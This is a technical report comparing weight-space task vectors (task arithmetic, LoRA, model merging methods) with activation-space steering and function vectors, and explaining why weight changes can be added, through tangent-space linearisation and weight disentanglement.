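# Task vectors in weight space and in activation space: how they relate

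## What are the two kinds of task vector?

A task vector is a list of numbers that represents a task, such as translating into French, or a trait, such as flattery, and that can be added to a neural network. Adding the vector brings out the behaviour, and subtracting it weakens the behaviour. Researchers use task vectors mostly with language models, to change a model with little compute, combine the skills of several models, or study how a network represents a task.

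The term "task vector" refers to two different objects. One is the difference between two sets of weights, the stored numbers that make up a model. The other is a vector of activations, the temporary numbers a model computes while it processes a text. People scale, add and subtract both with formulas that look nearly the same, but the two vectors act in different places in the network.

### Weights and activations

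Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks. Each block has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a small feed-forward network, called the multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes each token's vector separately. Each part adds its output to the token's vector, and this running total is called the residual stream. After the last block, the model converts the final vector into a probability for each possible next token.

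A model's weights are the entries of the matrices it uses to process text. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same whatever text comes in. Activations are the vectors the model computes as it processes a particular text. They change if one word of the prompt changes, and they are gone when the run ends. *Activation Addition* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) ran its main experiments on GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion weights but only 1,600 numbers per token in its residual stream.

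### A difference between weights

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, more specific dataset. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so the change contains as many numbers as the model has weights. For GPT-3, that is 175 billion numbers per task, which is awkward to store for each customer or use.

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a way to fine-tune a model by training far fewer weights. They freeze a weight matrix W0, of size d × k, and learn two thin matrices, B of size d × r and A of size r × k, where r is much smaller than d or k. The layer then computes W0x + BAx for an input x. B starts at zero, so training begins exactly at the base model. The product BA has rank at most r, so its outputs span at most r independent directions. On GPT-3, whose vectors have 12,288 entries, a rank of one or two was enough in some of their tests. With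 rank four, and only two of the attention matrices adapted in each block, the stored file shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. After training, one can add BA to W0 and run the model at its original speed.

The name "task vector" comes from Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. Write θ0 for all the weights of the base model in one long list, and θ_ft for the same list after fine-tuning. The task vector is the entry-by-entry difference, and one edits a model by adding a multiple of it:

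τ = θ_ft − θ0

θ_new = θ0 + λτ

Setting λ = 1 gives the fine-tuned model, and λ = 0 gives the base model. Negative values move the weights from the base model in the direction opposite to fine-tuning. For instance, to make GPT-2 less toxic, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned it on toxic comments and then subtracted the resulting task vector from the base model. They chose λ by trying values on held-out data. The edited model is the same size as the original and takes no more compute to run.

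The subtraction requires two models whose weights correspond one to one. Ilharco and colleagues therefore used only models that can learn a new task without new parameters, such as text-to-text models. A new output layer would have no matching weights in the base model to subtract.

A LoRA is also a task vector in weight space. The difference between the fine-tuned and base weights is BA in each matrix the LoRA adapts and zero everywhere else. Adding two LoRAs means adding their products, B1A1 + B2A2. Adding the factors separately gives (B1 + B2)(A1 + A2), which also contains the unwanted cross terms B1A2 and B2A1.

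### A vector added to activations

Steering leaves the weights alone. While the model runs, one intervenes at a chosen layer and replaces the activation h with

h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α sets its strength. What remains is to find a good v.

Turner and colleagues got their vector from a single pair of prompts, for example "Love" and "Hate". They ran the model on each prompt, recorded the residual stream just before a given layer, and subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations. They then multiplied the difference by a coefficient, typically between 3 and 15, and added it to the activations at the start of a new prompt. With this vector added, GPT-2-XL completed "I hate you because" with a declaration of affection. Using the "Love" activations alone worked less well. Subtracting the "Hate" activations helps to cancel whatever the two prompts have in common.

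One pair of prompts is a noisy sample, though. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, objected that the single-pair method did not work consistently across behaviours or prompts, and averaged over hundreds of pairs instead. Each of their pairs consists of one multiple-choice question with two different answer letters at the end, one letter for the behaviour in question and one for its opposite. The steering vector is the mean difference at the answer letter:

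v = (1/N) Σ [h(question, positive answer) − h(question, negative answer)]

They add it at every position after the user's prompt. Large multipliers spoil the text, so in practice the strength has a ceiling.

The texts do not have to be strictly paired. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026), the vector is the average activation over 50 texts that show a concept, minus the average over 50 texts that lack it. For paired texts, this equals the average of the differences within each pair. Other methods include training a linear classifier on the two sets and using its weights as v, and taking the main axis along which the differences vary. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) lists the alternatives but uses difference of means for its own steering vectors because that method is simpler and well supported.

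Averaging has a mathematical justification. Suppose that each example i needs its own shift δᵢ in the activations. Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Transmuting prompts into weights* that the mean of the δᵢ is the single vector with the smallest total squared error against them. But if the examples need very different shifts, even this best single vector will fit most of them badly.

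The same subtraction also works between two models. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) subtracts the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on the same prompts, then averages the differences. This mean-difference vector is in activation space but captures the effect of a change in weights, so it is the most direct link between the two kinds of task vector.

### A vector read from worked examples

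A third recipe starts from in-context learning, a language model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt. Given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a model will answer "Yellow". In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) asked whether the model compresses the examples into one vector.

To extract the vector, they put the examples in a prompt that ends with a dummy query, such as "Plum →", so that the vector cannot contain the answer to the real query. They record the activation at the final arrow after some middle layer L. Then they run the model on the real query, "Corn →", without examples, and replace the arrow's activation at layer L with the recorded one. Across 18 simple tasks and seven models, this kept around 80–90% of the accuracy that the full prompt gave. Without the vector or examples, the models reached 10–20%.

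Hendel and colleagues also tested what happens when the vector conflicts with the prompt. They gave the model examples of one task, such as turning verbs into the past tense, and inserted the vector for another, such as turning verbs into "-ing" forms. The model did the inserted vector's task 95% of the time in that case, and 77% and 78% of the time in two others. All the tasks had one-token answers, so the result may not hold for tasks with longer answers.

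Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the parts of the network that carry the task. Attention consists of many separate units, or heads, each of which adds its own vector to the residual stream. They proceeded in four steps:

1. For each task, average each head's output at the last token over many prompts with correct examples.
2. Run the model on prompts with shuffled answers, where the task is hard to infer.
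3. In those runs, replace one head's output at a time with its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
4. Pick the heads with the largest rise across all tasks and sum their averages for the task at hand.

The sum is the function vector. Todd and colleagues used ten of the 448 heads in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Adding the vector about a third of the way up the network raised accuracy on prompts without examples from 5.5% to 57.5% across six tasks. For Llama 2 70B, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. They counted only queries that the model could answer with ten examples in its prompt, so the figures measure how much of an existing ability the vector recovers.

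Todd and colleagues also tried a simpler method, adding the average of the whole residual stream at the last token, but it reached just 9.5% in GPT-J. This seems to conflict with Hendel's 80–90%, but Hendel and colleagues tuned the layer for each model and overwrote the activation instead of adding to it. Overwriting is the same as adding the recorded vector minus the current activation. Because the current activation depends on the query, this is not quite steering in the sense of h + αv.

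How the model builds and uses these vectors "remains poorly understood", according to *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025). Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026) propose a way to judge them in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*. They took four extraction methods, including Hendel's and Todd's, and measured how far the next-token probabilities with the vector differ from those with the full prompt. On Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, a closer match went with higher accuracy. Their own method replaces the fixed vector with a fitted matrix M that predicts the needed shift from the current activation, so that h becomes h + Mh. It beat the earlier methods by 9.2% in average accuracy over eight classification benchmarks and five models. This shift varies with the input, as the effect of a weight change does.

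### One name for different objects

A paper with "task vectors" in its title may be about either kind. Hendel and colleagues say in a footnote that they "overload" Ilharco's term because the motivation is similar. Todd and colleagues keep the two apart, using "task vectors" for Ilharco's weight changes and calling Hendel's vectors a "cousin" of their own function vectors. Turner and colleagues include Ilharco's work in a table of steering-vector methods, though in a column for methods that act on weights. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, drop that distinction and cite Ilharco, Hendel and Todd together as sources of steering vectors. Kwon and colleagues note that the term began in weight space, then use it for activations.

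This report uses longer names to avoid confusion. A *weight-space task vector*, τ, is the fine-tuned weights minus the base weights, and *task arithmetic* means scaling, adding and subtracting these vectors. A *steering vector* is any fixed vector added to activations at inference, however it was produced. An *in-context task vector* is an activation vector read from a model with worked examples in its prompt, and it makes the model do the task without those examples. A *function vector* is the kind of in-context task vector that Todd and colleagues build from attention heads.

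The 2023 paper that introduced activation addition described task arithmetic as a "dual" version of its own technique. The paper did not define the word mathematically, and it seems best to read it as a remark about symmetry, since both methods use the same subtraction, one on weights and the other on activations.

They thought activation addition had advantages over task arithmetic. Task arithmetic needs fine-tuning, whereas activation addition needs only forward passes, so new ideas are quick to try. Steering also leaves the weights unchanged, so anything already learned about how they work still holds. Their boldest claim, offered as speculation, was that steering might reach properties that fine-tuning misses, because a model trained to give nice answers may simply memorise nice answers.

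Making a steering vector takes less compute than fine-tuning, though the saving is modest for small models. Panickssery and colleagues report that making one for Llama 2 7B took under five minutes on one GPU, while fine-tuning the model on 1,000 examples took ten minutes on two GPUs. The inventors of activation addition acknowledged that fine-tuned edits may combine as well as steering vectors do. They also did not expect steering to replace training, since it can only use abilities the model already has. An hour's search for a vector that would make GPT-2-XL speak French failed.

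### How the two compare

The most obvious difference is size. For GPT-3, a full weight-space task vector has about 14 million times as many entries as a steering vector at one layer. Fine-tuning is less necessary for making a weight-space task vector than it was in 2023, since *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (2026) describes a way to compute a weight change directly from a steering vector.

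The two kinds of task vector differ in whether what they add depends on the input. A steering vector adds the same v whether the text is a recipe or a contract, although its effect on the final answer still varies because later layers respond to v and the text together. Changing a weight matrix by ΔW adds ΔWx to its output, which varies with the matrix's input x.

A weight change acts like a steering vector only if its effects add up through the whole network and are also roughly constant across inputs. Effects can add up without being constant. At a single matrix, two weight changes add exactly, because (ΔW1 + ΔW2)x = ΔW1x + ΔW2x for any x, but each term still changes with x.

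| | Weight-space task vector | Steering vector |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | As many as the model has (175 billion for GPT-3); far fewer to store with LoRA | The width of the residual stream (12,288 for GPT-3) for each layer steered |
| What one needs to make it | Normally a fine-tuned model and its base | Usually forward passes on contrasting texts or worked examples |
| Does it persist in the model? | Yes, once added to the weights | No, one must add it again on every run |
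| Does its effect depend on the input? | Yes, already at the layer where the weights change | The shift itself is constant; its effect on later layers varies |

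## What can be done by adding and subtracting them?

In 2022 Ilharco and colleagues tried three operations on weight-space task vectors. They added several vectors to get one model with several skills, subtracted a vector to remove a skill or habit, and combined three vectors to get a model that could do a fourth task for which they had little or no data. Researchers have since tried similar arithmetic in activation space, on steering vectors and function vectors, and it often works there too. In both spaces, vectors tend to interfere with each other as one adds more.

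### Adding tasks

Most of the 2022 experiments used CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with written class names, so it can take on new classes without new weights. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies on eight datasets, among them cars, textures, traffic signs, handwritten digits and satellite photos. They then added the task vectors to the base model:

θ_new = θ0 + λ(τ1 + τ2 + …)

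A single coefficient, λ, multiplies the whole sum of task vectors. Values of 0.3 to 0.5 were often close to the best, so each task vector is usually scaled to half its original size or less.

*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* scores a merged model by dividing its accuracy on each task by that of a model fine-tuned for that task alone. Merging two tasks kept 98.9% of the fine-tuned models' accuracy on average. When all eight vectors were available, the best merged model reached 91.2%, while a model trained jointly on all eight datasets reached 99.4%. Addition is therefore less accurate than joint training, but it needs none of the original training data, and one can add a ninth task without starting again.

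Adding task vectors also worked on models that other people had trained. The team downloaded six versions of T5, a text-to-text language model, fine-tuned for tasks such as summarising news and answering questions. When they merged these models in pairs, the merged models kept an average of 96.7% of the fine-tuned models' performance. In another test, they searched 427 public checkpoints for vectors that would improve four T5 classifiers, but the best ones raised the average score only from 78.1 to 78.6.

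All these models started from the same base. Fine-tuning with a high learning rate, which moves the weights in larger steps, made the vectors combine less well, even when the individual models were still fairly accurate.

### Why summed task vectors interfere

Cosine similarity is a common way to compare two vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles (orthogonal). In the CLIP experiments, most pairs of task vectors had a similarity close to 0, and pairs from related tasks, such as two datasets of digits, were somewhat higher. Ilharco and colleagues speculated that this near-orthogonality lets the vectors be added with little interference.

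However, orthogonal task vectors can still interfere when added. *Model merging with SVD to tie the Knots* (2024) gives a counterexample. Take a network with two weights, f(x) = w2 · ReLU(w1 · x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and both weights start at zero. One model learns w1 = 1 and w2 = 1, so its output is positive only for positive x. Another learns w1 = −1 and w2 = 1, so its output is positive only for negative x. The task vectors (1, 1) and (−1, 1) are orthogonal, but their sum is (0, 2), which outputs zero for every input. Scaling them unequally doesn't help, because the vector with the larger coefficient determines which inputs get a positive output. The example is a bit unfair, since the two models give different outputs for the same inputs and no single model could match both. But it shows that the angle between two weight changes isn't enough to predict what the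 network will do with their sum. Besides, in a space with hundreds of millions of dimensions, even random vectors are almost always close to orthogonal.

Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, look for the trouble in individual weights. A weight that matters for one task may have changed only slightly and unimportantly for the others, so averaging dilutes the change that matters. Two tasks may also push the same weight in opposite directions and cancel out. TIES deals with this in three steps:

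1. In each task vector, keep the largest entries (20% in their default recipe) and set the rest to zero.
2. For each weight, add up the positive and the negative changes across tasks, and choose the sign with the larger total.
3. Average only the changes that have that sign.

The first step barely lowers performance by itself, since a model with only the top 20% of its changes performs about as well as one with all of them. With settings tuned on held-out data, TIES raised the average score of merged T5-large models from 73.3 to 76.9 and that of a large CLIP model from 84.5 to 86.0. The separate specialists scored 88.8 and 94.2, so much of the gap remained. Without held-out data for tuning, TIES scored 69.7 on the smaller T5-base, compared with 73.2 for plain addition.

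DARE, introduced by Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023) in *Language Models are Super Mario*, sets each entry of the task vector to zero with probability p and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p) to preserve the expected output of each weight matrix. With fewer nonzero entries, task vectors overlap less when added together. In ordinary fine-tuned language models, DARE could drop 90% of the entries, and sometimes 99%, with little loss in performance.

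The expected output is not the whole story, because random dropping also adds noise. *What a Weight Update Buys* (2026) derives an approximate formula for the damage, measured as the KL divergence (a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between the model's outputs with and without dropping:

expected damage ≈ ½ · p/(1 − p) · Σ Fᵢᵢ Δᵢ²

Here Δᵢ is the change in weight i, and Fᵢᵢ measures how sensitive the model's output is to that weight. The factor p/(1 − p) is 9 when 90% of the entries are dropped and 99 when 99% are, so DARE can work only if the changes are small. Yu and colleagues found that in the models where DARE worked, fine-tuning had usually changed weights by less than 0.002. DARE failed after continued pre-training, which changed weights by up to about 0.03. The formula also underestimates the damage when changes are large. In R1-Distill, a reasoning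 model whose weight vector had moved by 12% of its length, dropping half the entries did 2.1 times the predicted damage.

KnOTS, the method that the counterexample above was meant to motivate, is for merging LoRAs. *Model merging with SVD to tie the Knots* reports that LoRA updates for different tasks produce much less similar outputs from the same inputs than full fine-tuning updates do, and that they merge badly. KnOTS places the updates side by side and applies a singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a matrix into independent directions, which rewrites each update as

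ΔWᵢ = UΣVᵢᵀ

All tasks now share the output directions U and their sizes Σ, so only the Vᵢ need to be merged, for instance with TIES. This raised TIES from 63.7% to 68.0% of the specialists' accuracy on eight image tasks, and from 90.0% to 92.9% on six language tasks with Llama 3 8B. KnOTS makes no difference to plain addition, since adding the Vᵢ and multiplying by UΣ gives back the sum of the updates. *PGSB* (2026) objects that KnOTS gives the tasks common output directions but not common input directions, and that the decomposition takes a lot of computation for large matrices.

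These methods may not help much with the models people find online. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) merged fine-tuned checkpoints from four model families, twelve per base model, and tested the results on sixteen benchmarks. Only plain task arithmetic reliably produced a model better than the base and every checkpoint merged into it. TIES and four other methods gave no such gain, and they lowered performance when poorly tuned. This is compatible with the success of TIES in 2023 on an easier test, which measured how much of several specialist models' skill a merged model keeps.

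### Subtracting a task

Ilharco and colleagues subtracted task vectors to lower a model's accuracy on one task without changing it on others. On the largest CLIP model, this lowered accuracy on the target task from 64.8% to 19.0%, averaged over the eight tasks. Accuracy on ImageNet, a general image dataset they used as the control, fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%. A random vector of the same size lowered target accuracy by only four points, so the direction matters. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to get the task wrong, lowered target accuracy to 3.9% but also lowered ImageNet accuracy to 16.3%.

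The language experiment used GPT-2 Large and the toxic-comment vector described earlier. The researchers generated 1,000 texts from a provocative opening and scored them with a toxicity classifier. Subtracting the vector cut the share of toxic texts from 4.8% to 0.8%, while fine-tuning on non-toxic comments only cut it to 1.8%. Subtraction slightly raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, from 16.4 to 16.9. The effect on toxicity was much weaker in GPT-2 Small, where the share of toxic texts fell from 3.7% to 2.5%.

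The side effects are small partly because λ was chosen to limit them. The image experiments used the largest λ that kept at least 95% of the control accuracy, and the text experiments used the largest that kept perplexity within 0.5 of the original. Subtraction still caused a lot of forgetting within those limits. It worked best where fine-tuning had improved the model a lot. If a model already shows a behaviour strongly, fine-tuning changes it little, so there is little for subtraction to reverse.

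A single control task can easily miss damage. In August 2026, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*, published a much more thorough test on robot policies, models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They started from a policy with ten skills in a simulator, such as opening a drawer, and subtracted the vector for one skill at a time:

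θ_edit = θ_multi − ατ

where θ_multi is the ten-skill policy and τ comes from a separate model fine-tuned on the one skill. After each edit they ran all ten skills.

At α = 1, five of the ten subtractions roughly worked, cutting success at the target skill to 15% or less while the other nine skills averaged over 40%. Three did not remove the target skill, and the other two made the whole policy collapse. Wang and colleagues then tuned α for the first five skills and tested them from new starting positions. All five target skills failed in all 20 trials, but the other skills kept on average only 52% of their original success rate, ranging from 78% after one edit to 4% after another. Every edit badly damaged at least one skill that seemed unrelated.

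The cosine similarity between skill vectors averaged 0.011 and did not predict which skills would survive. On three other sets of robot tasks, where skills share more movements or sub-goals, the skills did not separate cleanly. Subtracting several vectors was worse still. Success on the remaining skills fell to 10% with two vectors, and the policy failed at everything with three or more, even though α was reduced as the number of vectors grew.

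The skill also came back quickly. After 250 steps of fine-tuning, an edited policy succeeded 85% of the time again, while a model that had never learned the skill was still at 0%. This was a test of one skill with one training run, but it suggests that subtraction hides a skill more than it deletes it, and so is not a reliable way to remove a dangerous ability permanently.

Park and Cho (2026), in *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, try to remove a task more cleanly by subtracting its effect on the model's outputs. Using unlabelled images and the task's class names, they measure how much fine-tuning changed the similarity between each image and each name. They then flip the sign of these changes and edit the model to reproduce them. One version solves for a linear map and folds it into the last layer, and the other trains a LoRA. The results below are accuracies in percent, averaged over 32 combinations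 of model and task.

| Method | Removed task | CIFAR-100 (control) | ImageNet (control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 58.3 | 77.0 | 71.5 |
| Subtract the weight-space task vector | 28.2 | 63.5 | 70.0 |
| Linear map in the last layer | 22.1 | 74.3 | 67.3 |
| Trained LoRA | 26.4 | 75.6 | 70.2 |

Weight subtraction appears harmless on ImageNet, the control used in 2022, but it lowers accuracy on CIFAR-100, another general image dataset, by 13.4 points. The linear map has the opposite problem and does more harm on ImageNet than weight subtraction. The LoRA version has the best balance, but it needs a separate training run for each edit. Both alternatives to weight subtraction need images from the task. Park and Cho ran every method at full strength, whereas the 2022 experiments tuned λ to protect the control, so Park and Cho's comparison may be slightly unfair to weight subtraction. Working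 with outputs has the advantage that the change can come from a different model. Removing a task that way lowered CIFAR-100 accuracy by 4.5 points.

### Task analogies

The last of the 2022 operations follows the pattern "A is to B as C is to D":

τ_D ≈ τ_C + (τ_B − τ_A)

Ilharco and colleagues used task vectors to classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative with labels only for Amazon reviews. They took the vector for Amazon sentiment, added a vector from training on unlabeled Yelp text, and subtracted one from training on unlabeled Amazon text. The difference between the last two vectors should capture how Yelp text differs from Amazon text.

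The gains were small. With T5-base and Amazon as the target, the analogy reached 92.7% accuracy, compared with 90.8% for a model trained only on Yelp labels and 93.2% for one trained on Amazon labels. With the largest T5 and Yelp as the target, it added only 0.1 points. The same method helped CLIP recognise sketches of objects when only photos of them were available, using other objects with both photos and sketches. Accuracy rose by 3.4 points on average, about as much as from collecting and labelling about 100 examples.

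In another test, they built a "king" classifier from the vectors for "queen", "man" and "woman". The largest CLIP model's accuracy on pictures of kings rose from 0% to 100%, and the smallest model's rose to 30%. CLIP had already learned to recognize kings, but the researchers replaced the category names with the word "something" to stop it using that knowledge, so the model was learning to attach a new label to a familiar concept. Park and Cho report that analogies did not work with their output-based method.

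### Adding and subtracting steering vectors

Adding a steering vector (positive α) pushes the model towards the behaviour, and subtracting it (negative α) pushes the model away.

In a later version of their paper, *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), Turner and colleagues steered GPT-2-XL towards weddings, for example, by subtracting a blank prompt, with a coefficient of 1. Adding the vector at later layers steered more strongly, but changing the last residual stream reliably broke the model's syntax. They found most of their example pairs in less than ten minutes each.

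Panickssery and colleagues used the averaged version to strengthen and weaken behaviours of Llama 2. Others have since studied it most closely on refusal, the tendency to decline harmful requests. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025), for example, subtracts the activations for complying from those for refusing at every layer, in models with 7 to 70 billion weights. It then tries the layers one at a time, because the method doesn't specify which one to use.

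*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that the method does not account for how much of the behaviour is already present. If a model is about to refuse one request and answer another, adding the same αv shifts its activations from two different starting points, so α alone does not determine how the model ends up behaving. Similarly, the effect of weight subtraction depends on how strong the behaviour was to begin with.

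### Inserting and summing tasks from examples

In-context task vectors, as Hendel and colleagues use them, don't really allow arithmetic, because they replace an activation instead of being added to it. They have no coefficient to adjust, and inserting a second vector at the same place would erase the first.

Function vectors are different because one adds them to the model's activations. Todd and colleagues tested whether they could build a vector for a new task from the vectors of simpler ones. For example, to get a vector for reading a list of countries and giving the capital of the last one, they took the vector for "give the capital of the first", added the vector for "copy the last", and subtracted the vector for "copy the first". This is the same formula as for analogies between weight-space task vectors. It worked for some combinations of tasks but not others, so one has to check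 each case.

A function vector may also be narrower than its name suggests. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) compares the attention heads that make up function vectors with heads that represent a concept the same way across question formats, such as open-ended and multiple choice. The top 20 heads of each kind had almost no overlap. The heads that trigger a task are therefore largely separate from those that represent the concept more generally, which might be one reason the sums are unreliable.

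How a vector is extracted also affects what it is good for. In 2024, *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks* compared function vectors with in-context vectors. In-context vectors are closer to ordinary steering vectors because they capture the main difference between the two sides of worked examples, such as rude and polite versions of a sentence. They were better at shifting the model's general behaviour, while function vectors were better at tasks that need a precise answer, and neither was good at both.

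### The same failure in activation space

The two kinds of arithmetic have the same ingredients: a scale, a sign and a sum. To combine several steering vectors, one adds

α1v1 + α2v2 + …

to the activations, just as one adds a scaled sum of task vectors to the weights. And the vectors interfere here too.

*ORBIT* (2026) identifies two causes. The first is that steering vectors for different traits can differ a lot in length, so the longest dominates the sum, and which one is longest changes from layer to layer. The second is that the vectors overlap. In one layer, the vectors for "concise" and "expert" had a cosine similarity of −0.45, so adding them partly cancels both. The vectors for "casual" and "empathetic" had one of 0.46, so adding them overshoots. Both overlaps are far larger in magnitude than the 0.011 that Wang and colleagues measured between robot skills in weight space.

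In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) made steering vectors for 36 writing styles, such as formal tone, rhyme and emojis, and combined them in two models with 7 and 8 billion weights. A language model graded how strongly each style came through, from 0 to 100. Using two vectors at once lowered these scores by 16 to 40 points compared with using each alone, depending on the model and the method of combining them.

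Some of that loss comes from dilution. Two of the methods average the vectors, which halves the strength of each, much as a λ of 0.3 to 0.5 weakens each task in a merged model. But when Subbiah and colleagues kept the vectors at full strength, the text scored between 37 and 56 for coherence, well below their threshold of 75. Averaging the vectors after scaling them to equal length kept the text coherent, but one style often dominated the other. With four styles at once, on summaries and emails, most methods produced no measurable trace of the requested styles, or even their opposites.

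One of the full-strength methods removes any overlap between two vectors at the same layer before adding them. It gave the smallest loss of style in Llama 3.1 8B, about 16 points, but the coherence score was only 56. In activation space, too, making vectors orthogonal does not stop them from interfering.

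## Why can weight changes be added at all?

The success of task arithmetic is a little surprising, because the effect of changing one weight in a deep network depends on the values of many others. Two fine-tuning runs may each change millions of weights, and nothing in the architecture guarantees that adding the changes together will preserve the effect of each. The standard explanation starts from the fact that a smooth function is nearly linear close enough to any point, so the effects of small changes nearly add.

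### The tangent-space account

Let f(x; θ) be the model's output for an input x when its weights are θ. For simplicity, take the output to be a single number, such as the score for one class. Expanding f around the base weights θ0 and keeping only the first-order term gives the *linearised model*:

f_lin(x; θ0 + τ) = f(x; θ0) + τ · ∇f(x; θ0)

The gradient ∇f(x; θ0) has one entry per weight, which is the rate at which the output for x changes as that weight moves away from its base value. The dot product multiplies each weight's change by its rate and adds the products. Geometrically, f_lin is the tangent to the network at θ0.

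Now apply two task vectors at once:

f_lin(x; θ0 + τ1 + τ2) − f(x; θ0) = τ1 · ∇f(x; θ0) + τ2 · ∇f(x; θ0)

Adding task vectors adds their effects. Multiplying a task vector τ by λ multiplies its effect by λ, and negating τ reverses the effect. Unlike a steering vector's shift, the effect varies with the input x, because the gradient depends on x.

For a real network, the Taylor expansion also has higher-order terms, starting with ½ τᵀHτ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of f. Setting τ = τ1 + τ2 produces a cross term, τ1ᵀHτ2, that is absent when either vector is added alone. Halving both vectors halves their first-order effects but quarters the cross term, so small changes add more accurately than large ones. This is consistent with Ilharco and colleagues' finding that high learning rates made task vectors harder to combine.

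The account fails completely for the two-weight network from the previous section, f(x) = w2 · ReLU(w1 · x). When both weights are zero, the gradient is zero for every input. The linearised model therefore predicts that fine-tuning does not change the output, and the entire effect of the two task vectors comes from the terms it leaves out.

The same expansion also describes how a linearised model learns. In gradient descent, every update is a weighted sum of the gradients for the training examples. Training on an example x′ therefore changes the output for another input x in proportion to

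k(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ0) · ∇f(x′; θ0)

This function is the *neural tangent kernel*, or NTK. It is large when the outputs for x and x′ depend on the same weights in the same way, and zero when training on one has no effect on the other. After fine-tuning on examples x₁, x₂ and so on, the linearised model computes

f_lin(x) = f(x; θ0) + Σ βᵢ k(xᵢ, x)

where training determines the coefficients βᵢ. In theory, an infinitely wide network behaves exactly like this throughout training. For real networks it is an approximation, which is good as long as the weights barely move. Fine-tuning often moves them very little, so several researchers had suggested that task arithmetic works because fine-tuning stays in this linear regime.

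### Ordinary fine-tuning is not linear

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, tested that suggestion on CLIP, using the same eight image tasks as Ilharco and colleagues. They compared three procedures:

- **Ordinary fine-tuning:** train the network as usual and do arithmetic with the resulting task vectors.
- **Linearising afterwards:** take the same task vectors, but insert them into f_lin instead of the real network.
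- **Linearised fine-tuning:** train f_lin itself, and run the edited model as f_lin too.

The table gives average accuracies in percent for the smallest CLIP model, then the largest. For subtraction, it shows results for the strongest edit that kept at least 95% of the model's accuracy on ImageNet.

| | Accuracy after adding eight vectors | Share of single-task accuracy kept | Target accuracy after subtraction |
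|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 48.4 / 64.4 | – | 48.4 / 64.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.4 / 85.1 | 76.5 / 88.8 | 24.0 / 18.0 |
| Linearising afterwards | 57.1 / 75.2 | 81.9 / 90.0 | 14.8 / 12.1 |
| Linearised fine-tuning | 76.5 / 88.5 | 85.4 / 93.5 | 10.9 / 7.9 |

Ordinary fine-tuning does not stay in the linear regime, because linearising the models afterwards makes them much less accurate even on single tasks. In the smallest model, single-task accuracy is roughly 93% after ordinary fine-tuning, 70% when that model is then linearised, and 90% after linearised fine-tuning. These figures are estimated by dividing the first column by the second.

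That alone does not rule out the linear explanation, since arithmetic might use only the linear part of each task vector's effect. If so, the merged model would keep its accuracy when linearised, but its accuracy falls from 71.4% to 57.1%. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues conclude that task arithmetic in ordinary CLIP models also relies on non-linear effects.

However, the linearised versions keep a larger share of their single-task accuracy when merged, and they forget more when a vector is subtracted. Linearising after fine-tuning wastes this advantage because the task vectors came from training a different model. Fine-tuning the linearised model itself recovers most of the lost accuracy and beats ordinary fine-tuning at both addition and subtraction.

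Linearized fine-tuning gives somewhat lower single-task accuracy than ordinary fine-tuning, needs about twice the memory for training, and produces a model that takes two to three times as long to run. Its advantage when task vectors are added also shrinks with model size, from 5.1 points in the smallest model to 3.4 in the largest. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues suggest that larger models need to change each weight less to learn a task, so even ordinary fine-tuning stays closer to the tangent.

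### Weight disentanglement

In place of linearity, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues propose a condition they call *weight disentanglement*. Suppose each task t has its own set of inputs, D_t, and that these sets do not overlap. The task vectors are disentangled if, for all coefficients α in some range,

f(x; θ0 + Σ α_t τ_t) = f(x; θ0 + α_s τ_s) whenever x is in D_s

f(x; θ0 + Σ α_t τ_t) = f(x; θ0) whenever x is in none of the sets

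The merged model's output for a picture of a car is the same as if only the car vector had been added, and its output for a picture that belongs to none of the tasks is the same as the base model's. The output can be any function of α_s, linear or not. The condition also doesn't require accuracy, so task vectors that don't improve the model on any task can still be perfectly disentangled.

To measure how far a pair of task vectors falls short, they define the disentanglement error:

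ξ(α1, α2) = Σ_t E_{x∼D_t} [dist(f(x; θ0 + α_t τ_t), f(x; θ0 + α1τ1 + α2τ2))]

Here t is 1 or 2, and E is an average over test inputs from task t. For classifiers, dist is 1 if the two models predict different classes and 0 if they agree, so the error is the sum of two disagreement rates. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues computed this error for coefficients between −3 and 3, using 2,048 test images from each dataset. In ordinary CLIP models the error was low near the base model and rose once the coefficients passed 1, while in linearised models it stayed low over a much larger region.

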